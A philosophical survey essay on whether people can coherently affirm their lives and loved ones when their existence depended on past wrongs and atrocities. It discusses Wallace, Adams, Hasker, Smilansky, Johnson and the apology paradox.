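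### Can anyone intend the past?

Kolodny defends the principle in a short argument, which Oded Na'aman sets out and then attacks in *Can We Intend the Past?* (2017). To affirm someone's existence is to intend to bring it about if one could. If a past wrong was necessary for that existence, the wrong would be a necessary means, so one must intend it too. How long ago the wrong happened makes no difference. Kolodny therefore rejects Nagel's suggestion, in his London Review of Books review of the book, that affirmation has a "statute of limitations", so that people can take most of the world they did not create as simply given. Wallace also thinks that any such limit would be arbitrary.

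Na’aman accepts that Kolodny's argument is valid but denies that affirmation is like intention. A person cannot intend what she believes to be impossible, and she knows that she cannot change the past. Wallace answers that she intends only to change it if she could. But an intention whose condition can never hold does not require anyone to do anything. Na’aman could intend to run naked in the street if two and two made five, and he would still never have to intend to run naked. Regret, by contrast, makes sense only because the past cannot be changed.

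Jules Holroyd, in *On regretting things I didn't do and couldn't have done*, finds the comparison with intention especially strained for events outside anyone's control. To intend that a tsunami had not happened, a person must imagine going back in time with the power to stop the wave. Holroyd suggests that the person's attitude may simply be a desire that she stands behind. Wallace replies that people already plan for circumstances that may never arise, and that deciding what they would do in circumstances they know will not arise is only a small further step. A mother, for example, can give a definite answer when asked whether she would conceive the same child again.

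She can, and unlike Na'aman's plan for false arithmetic, her answer reveals something she cares about. But it may reveal only a preference, and the ranking shows that she can prefer the child to the child's absence without preferring the lie. If affirmation is a preference rather than a kind of intention, the mother may still rank what happened above the past with neither the lie nor the child, because she loves the child that much. She need not then extend the same ranking to every war and famine among the child's causes.

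Na’aman also argues that some wishes about the past involve no comparison. A diner who had the burger and wishes he had ordered the schnitzel is comparing two meals. If the burger gave him food poisoning, he may just wish he had not eaten it, without thinking of another meal. Na’aman wishes with all his heart that the Holocaust had not happened, although most of the people he loves would not exist without it. He denies that this wish commits him to preferring a history without them. This is a believable account of what people wish when they read about a horror. It is less helpful when someone asks him outright to compare the two histories, though he can refuse by saying that history is not his to choose.

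### Attachment to an actual life

Robert Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, gives a reason for preferring what actually happened that does not depend on Wallace's theory. He asks whether Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, could reasonably have wished as an adult, for her own sake, that she had kept them. Adams supposes that she would have had a better and happier life. But hardly a day of it would have resembled any day of her actual life after that age. Her skills and projects, and probably much of her character, had developed around being deaf and blind. Never having been deaf or blind would therefore have been very like never having existed. Since she had reason to be glad that she existed, Adams thinks she had no reason to wish that she had kept her sight and hearing.

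Adams concludes that people reasonably care about the particular contents of their lives as well as about being the same person. This attachment grows over time. Ten years after a misfortune, a woman may still think that the life she had planned would have been better, but no longer wish she had lived it, because it would not have included her present friends and work. She did not have this reason to prefer her present life when the misfortune happened.

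Keller's loss was not the result of anyone's wrongdoing, but Camil Golub (2019), in *Making Peace with Moral Imperfection*, extends the idea to a person's own wrongs. In one case, an actor named Greta takes a job with a director she knows has been accused of sexual misconduct. In another, Tyler lies about his credentials on a job application. Both believe that what they did was wrong, all things considered, and neither would do anything similar again. Yet neither wishes, on balance, that the past had been different. Golub asks how it can be rational to hold these attitudes together.

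Self-interest can't justify Greta's attitude to the past, because it would equally justify another wrong that promised her the same benefits. The fact that nobody can change the past doesn't make it irrational to wish it different, since regret would then always be irrational, which it plainly is not. Nor can Golub appeal only to the lessons people learn from their mistakes, because some people learn nothing from them and others could have learned the same lessons in better ways.

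Golub's own answer is that a person's existing attachments count for more than ones she might form. Greta's job may have led to a relationship that matters greatly to her. The job may also have become part of her biographical identity, the story of who she is, which depends partly on how she interprets her past and partly on the facts. Being attached to something includes being unwilling to swap it for something better as soon as the chance arises. Greta may foresee that another wrong would lead to new attachments, but she does not have them yet, so they give her no comparable reason to do wrong again.

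Wallace thinks that unconditional affirmation rules out regret. Golub thinks that a person's attachments make it permissible not to regret a wrong, but that Greta would not be mistaken to regret hers. A grave enough wrong may outweigh a person's attachments and require regret. Golub thinks, for instance, that Christopher Wylie could reasonably regret both working for the political data firm Cambridge Analytica and the fact that the job has come to define him.

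This explains well why decent people can look back differently on similar lapses, but it is harder to apply when the attachment is to a child. Golub defines regret as preferring the closest past in which one did not make the mistake. If a child would not have existed without a grave wrong, requiring the parent to regret the wrong would mean requiring her to prefer a past without her child. Greta's and Tyler's cases do not test this, and Golub does not say how grave a wrong must be for regret to be required.

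### The bourgeois predicament

Wallace accepts the conclusion his critics try to avoid. He begins with people like himself, who are attached to expensive pursuits such as academic philosophy. He says the elite universities that support this work would arguably not function as they do without the oppression and inequality that shaped them. If so, philosophers who affirm their work are committed to affirming conditions they cannot endorse. Wallace calls this the bourgeois predicament.

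In the London Review of Books, Nagel calls it "pathologically pessimistic" to doubt that institutions like Berkeley, where Wallace teaches, would exist in a just world. If they would, injustice was not necessary for them. Nagel allows, however, that Wallace's argument applies to the economic inequality that supports affluent lives. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Wallace treats very different societies alike, since higher education does more to entrench privilege in Massachusetts than in Iceland. The reviewer is also surprised that Wallace defends the affirmation dynamic so little, given how much of the book depends on it.

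Wallace then extends the argument to everyone. For all anyone knows, the people we love exist only because of atrocities, in which case loving them commits us to affirming events that nobody could think worthy of affirmation. People hope to live lives they can affirm unconditionally, but in the world as it is they cannot. Wallace describes this as a modest form of nihilism. He thinks it brings out something true in Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence, according to which nobody can honestly affirm her own life unless she would will all of history to happen again.

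Kolodny objects that Wallace often infers from the fact that certain conditions do not deserve affirmation that their results do not deserve it either. Gauguin should not have left his family, but he may still have good reason to love the children he later had in Tahiti. Similarly, someone who paid too much for a ticket can still have good reason to take the trip. Wallace agrees, and replies that his nihilism applies only to unconditional affirmation of the past. People keep all their reasons to love one another and to carry on with their work, but love still commits them to affirming things that do not deserve it. With that clarification, he accepts Kolodny's remark that the conclusion "should not take the wind from our sails". The clarification also leaves rather little for the word "nihilism" to describe, since the only attitude that fails to make sense is one that Wallace cannot show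 it would be incoherent to give up.

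## May one be glad to exist if one's existence depended on an atrocity?

Wallace supposes that, for all anyone knows, atrocities are among the causes of everyone we love. In *Love and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (2006) finds one as recent as the life of his maternal grandfather, who went to France in the First World War as an American army chaplain. Mustard gas damaged his grandfather's breathing so badly that after several years he could hardly go on preaching. He became an editor at a religious publishing house and moved his family, including his fourteen-year-old daughter, hundreds of miles to Philadelphia. She later met Adams's father, who had lived in the area all his life. Without the war, Adams's parents would probably never have met.

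Few people can trace the connection so exactly, but nearly everyone's existence depends on past evils, and the share of evils it depends on grows the further back one looks. A person's existence depends on an evil only if that evil affected something that led to her conception. Many bad events in the year before she was conceived happened too far away to affect her parents. But every earlier couple in her family tree also had to conceive at the right moment, and ten generations back the tree has 1,024 places. A war or famine that disturbed any one of those couples could have prevented her from existing. Adams concluded in 1979 that none of us would have existed without nearly all the evils in a large part of the human past.

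Adams inferred that if your life is worth living on the whole, the earlier evils your existence depended on did not injure you, and neither the people who committed them nor a God who allowed them wronged you. He found this idea in the philosopher Leibniz, who was answering people angry with Adam and Eve for sinning. Leibniz compared them to a man of half-noble birth who resents his father for marrying a lower-born wife, forgetting that his father would have had a different child with another wife. The people who suffered from the evils can still complain, since they already existed. But having no complaint of your own doesn't settle much about what you should prefer. You can condemn a massacre that led to your existence for the sake of those who died in it, as you would condemn any crime against strangers.

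### Hasker's argument

William Hasker, a philosopher of religion, draws a stronger conclusion. He is answering people who reject belief in God out of moral outrage at the evils of the world. Drawing on Holloway Quarterly's *Hasker's Existential Argument*, one can set out his reasoning in seven steps:

1. I am glad, on the whole, that I exist.
2. To be glad on the whole that something is so is to prefer its being so to its not being so.
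3. If the major events of history had been different, I would in all probability not have existed.
4. If I am glad on the whole of one thing, and I know that it would not have been so without another, then I must rationally be glad on the whole of the other.
5. So I must be glad on the whole that history took the main course it did.
6. If I am glad of something, I cannot reasonably reproach anyone for it.
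7. So I cannot reproach God for the major events of history.

Someone who thinks a person is a soul could reject the third step, because God might have put the same soul into a different body. But as Adams says of such possibilities, there is no reason to believe that this would have happened.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth step. This step resembles Wallace's affirmation dynamic, except that Hasker bases it on preference and Wallace on the likeness to intention. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Adams discusses, has an example that seems to refute this step. A man assaults someone and then, to make amends, nurses his victim back to health. He is glad that he nursed the victim, which he would not have done without the assault, but he need not be glad of the assault.

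Hasker could answer that the man is not glad of the nursing on the whole, because he would prefer a past with neither the assault nor the nursing. This answer saves the fourth step by assuming that being glad of something on the whole means preferring what happened to every realistic past without it. But that assumption makes the first step a much stronger claim than it seemed. A woman who says she is glad to exist may mean only that she is glad her parents had her, not that she prefers the actual past to one in which the Holocaust never happened and she was never born.

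The sixth step is doubtful too, because a daughter can be glad to exist and still reproach her father for deceiving her mother into having a child.

### Love and the victims

Adams does not think Woodward's example shows how to be glad of a person. The man who nurses his victim is making the best of a bad situation, and Adams denies that anyone can love another person in that spirit. He finds it harder to say what a professional nurse should prefer if caring for the sick gives her life much of its meaning. Her compassion gives her a reason to prefer a world without disease, but that world would be so unlike ours that it might contain few of the people and projects she cares about.

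Adams thinks that loving someone requires being glad that the person exists. He also thinks it would be callous to let that gladness cancel one's horror at the past, so he recommends ambivalence and considers two ways to organise it. One is to judge each event separately, being glad of a friend and sorry about the war, and refuse to combine the verdicts. Adams calls this approach Manichean, after the religion that saw the world as a struggle between good and evil. The other, which he prefers, is to place particular regrets, however intense, within a larger gladness about human life. He suspects that only religious hope about how history will end could justify this larger gladness.

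Adams thinks that if someone does not wish, all things considered, that she had never existed, she cannot coherently wish, all things considered, that anything her existence required had never happened. His own preference therefore commits him to not wishing, all things considered, that the First World War had never happened, since his existence depended on it. He admits that this is hard to accept, and asks whether it is monstrous to rank our existence above the horrors of that war.

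His defence rests on how the victims themselves came to exist. If we regret the war, we should regret it chiefly for the victims' sake. But they too owed their existence to earlier catastrophes. If we also wish those catastrophes had not happened, we wish for a world in which neither we nor the victims would have existed, and it makes little sense to give up our existence for them.

This argument works against someone who wishes away all the evils of history at once, but not against someone who wishes only that the war of 1914 had not happened. The soldiers who died in it were already alive, and she prefers a past in which they live longer. She can separately wish, for the sake of other people, that an earlier war had not happened. If either wish came true, the people for whose sake she made it would still have existed.

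### Should one prefer never to have existed?

Smilansky (2013), in *Morally, should we prefer never to have existed?*, accepts the conclusion that Adams resists. Most people now alive would not exist if historical evils such as the Holocaust, the First World War and slavery had not happened, so they face what he calls a package deal: either the calamity and themselves, or neither. Smilansky finds a strong case that morality requires them to prefer neither. He means that a person should regret, all things considered, that this package came about, not that she should regret her existence in itself. It seems "hideous" to him that we would fail to prefer a past without slavery or the Holocaust just because our existence depended on them.

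This position is consistent with Smilansky's earlier argument that he need not be sorry about his sister's death, without which he would not have existed, though it looks like a reversal. He had claimed only that not being sorry is sometimes permissible. In passages quoted in *Morally, we should prefer to exist*, he says that people have some moral leeway about what to be sorry for, but that this leeway vanishes in the face of evil of such "magnitude and malevolence" as the Holocaust. It is less clear whether the leeway vanishes because of the magnitude or the malevolence.

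To test malevolence alone, suppose that somebody had murdered the sister. The murderer would deserve blame, but the baby would have lost no more than she did, and her brother would have just as much at stake. If he may give his own life special weight when illness killed her, it is hard to see why a murderer's motives should change that. To test magnitude alone, suppose that a man exists because of an epidemic that killed millions. Nobody meant any harm, but it seems nearly as bad to prefer the past with the epidemic as to prefer the past with the Holocaust. Smilansky himself counts natural tragedies among the calamities on which our existence depends.

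So scale explains more of the difference than malice does, and it explains it best if the leeway is a form of partiality. People may give extra weight to their own lives and the lives of those they love, but not unlimited weight. With that extra weight, these lives may outweigh one death but fall far short of outweighing six million. Adding the lives of most people now alive doesn't change this, because a history without the Holocaust would also have contained billions of people, though different ones. Considered impartially, their existence would make up for our absence, while nothing in the actual past makes up for the murders. Scale still gives no clear boundary, because the permission runs out somewhere between one infant and six million people, and nobody can say exactly where.

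Sean Johnson, who wrote *Morally, we should prefer to exist*, restates Smilansky's argument with three premises:

1. Without the Holocaust, I would never have existed.
2. The Holocaust is regrettable.
3. If the Holocaust is regrettable and I owe my existence to it, then my existence is regrettable too.

Johnson finds the first premise plausible and does not dispute the second. He rejects the third, which he calls Smilansky's closure principle. Smilansky counts something as regrettable only if it would be preferable overall that it had not happened. On a standard account of such "had not" statements, this means comparing what happened with the closest past in which it did not happen. Johnson describes four pasts and ranks them by closeness and by preference.

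| Past | Closeness to what happened | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| The Holocaust occurs and I exist | Actual | Third |
| The Holocaust occurs and I do not exist | Closest | Worst |
| Neither | More remote | Second |
| I exist and the Holocaust does not occur | Most remote | Best |

The Holocaust can be regrettable because the closest past without it, which contains neither the Holocaust nor me, ranks above the actual past. My existence is not regrettable, even though it depended on the Holocaust, because the closest past without me still includes the Holocaust and ranks below the actual past. If this ranking is possible, the third premise is false.

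The ranking has the same form as the ranking made by the woman who regrets her lie and is glad of her child. It is also a counterexample to Hasker's fourth step if being glad of something requires only comparing it with the closest alternative. Adams can still call his own principle a condition of coherence, but only because he defines wishing something away, all things considered, as wishing away everything that depended on it.

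Johnson achieves less than his title suggests. In his own ranking, a past with neither the Holocaust nor one's own existence is better than the actual past. Someone who accepts this ranking and faces Smilansky's package deal will prefer never to have existed. She therefore regrets her existence as part of the package, which is all Smilansky asked of her.

The title also claims that we morally ought to prefer existing, and showing that our existence is not regrettable is not enough to establish that. In the most realistic past where the Holocaust occurs and I do not exist, a different sperm reached the egg and my parents had another child. My friends and I have reason to prefer my existence to that child's, but there may be no impartial moral reason to prefer either.

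### Apologising for one's own origins

Officials who apologise on a government's behalf for slavery or for taking indigenous peoples' land often owe their existence to the same history. Thompson, an Australian philosopher, had such apologies in mind when she set out the apology paradox in 2000. Futility Closet's *The Apology Paradox* (2019) quotes a passage in which she asks how people who are glad to be alive can sincerely regret their ancestors' deeds if they would probably not exist without those deeds. Smilansky could keep his thoughts about his sister to himself, but an apology is addressed to people who may question whether it is sincere.

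In Thompson's solution, the apology expresses regret that we owe our existence to injustice, and a preference for having come into existence some other way. She concedes that this is not, strictly speaking, an apology for the deeds or an expression of regret that they happened. This is a problem for her solution, because the preference could be satisfied even if the injustice still happened. Suppose settlers had stolen the land, but our grandparents would have met even without the theft. Our existence would then not have depended on the theft, but the people who lost the land would be no better off.

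Nagasawa (2024), in *The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, interprets Thompson's preference as one for a past in which the injustice never happened and we still existed. The victims fare better in that past, and the preference is coherent because such a past is possible, however remote. But everybody would rank that past first, and the victims' descendants can still ask whether the speaker would prefer the more realistic past with neither the injustice nor the speaker. The solution fails in the personal case for the same reason. A brother can wish that his life had not depended on his sister's death, but he still has to decide between the actual past and one in which she lived and he never existed.

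Neil Levy's *The apology paradox and the non-identity problem* ties each judgement to its own time, a solution that suits apologies better. The settlers' act was wrong when they took the land, and the existence of people born much later was no reason to permit it. An apology can state that verdict, which nothing since has overturned, while the speaker's gladness to be alive belongs to a later point of view. But the victims' descendants may want more than a correct verdict about the past. If they ask whether the speaker would undo the theft now, a verdict tied to an earlier time does not answer them. The personal case depends on the same kind of question.

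For the gravest injustices, Smilansky's and Johnson's views together offer a more direct solution than either does alone. If Smilansky is right, the speaker ought to prefer that the injustice had not happened, even if she would then never have existed. If Johnson's ranking is coherent, she can prefer this and still be glad to be alive, because in being glad she compares her life with a past in which the injustice happened but she never existed. She can then sincerely apologise for the deed itself. This solution does not help with lesser wrongs, where she may be permitted to prefer the past in which she exists.

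Nagasawa argues that Thompson's solution also fails when the evil is natural selection. Human beings exist because of a process that guarantees pain for countless people and animals. Yet most people, including atheists, think it fitting to be grateful for existing in an environment they regard as not bad overall. Someone can wish she had existed without a particular war, but wishing she had existed without natural selection means wishing for different laws of nature, and perhaps for life as an immaterial spirit. Nagasawa thinks this amounts to rejecting the world for which she is grateful. He considers the problem worse for atheists, who cannot hope for an afterlife that would make up for the suffering. Kahane's *Optimism without theism?* replies to an earlier version of the argument, denying that gratitude for existing commits anyone to a judgment about the world as a whole. According to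 Sugeng's *Selfish Comparative Optimism*, Nagasawa answers that rational people who have children must implicitly believe that the world is good overall. But parents need only expect that their own child's life will go well.
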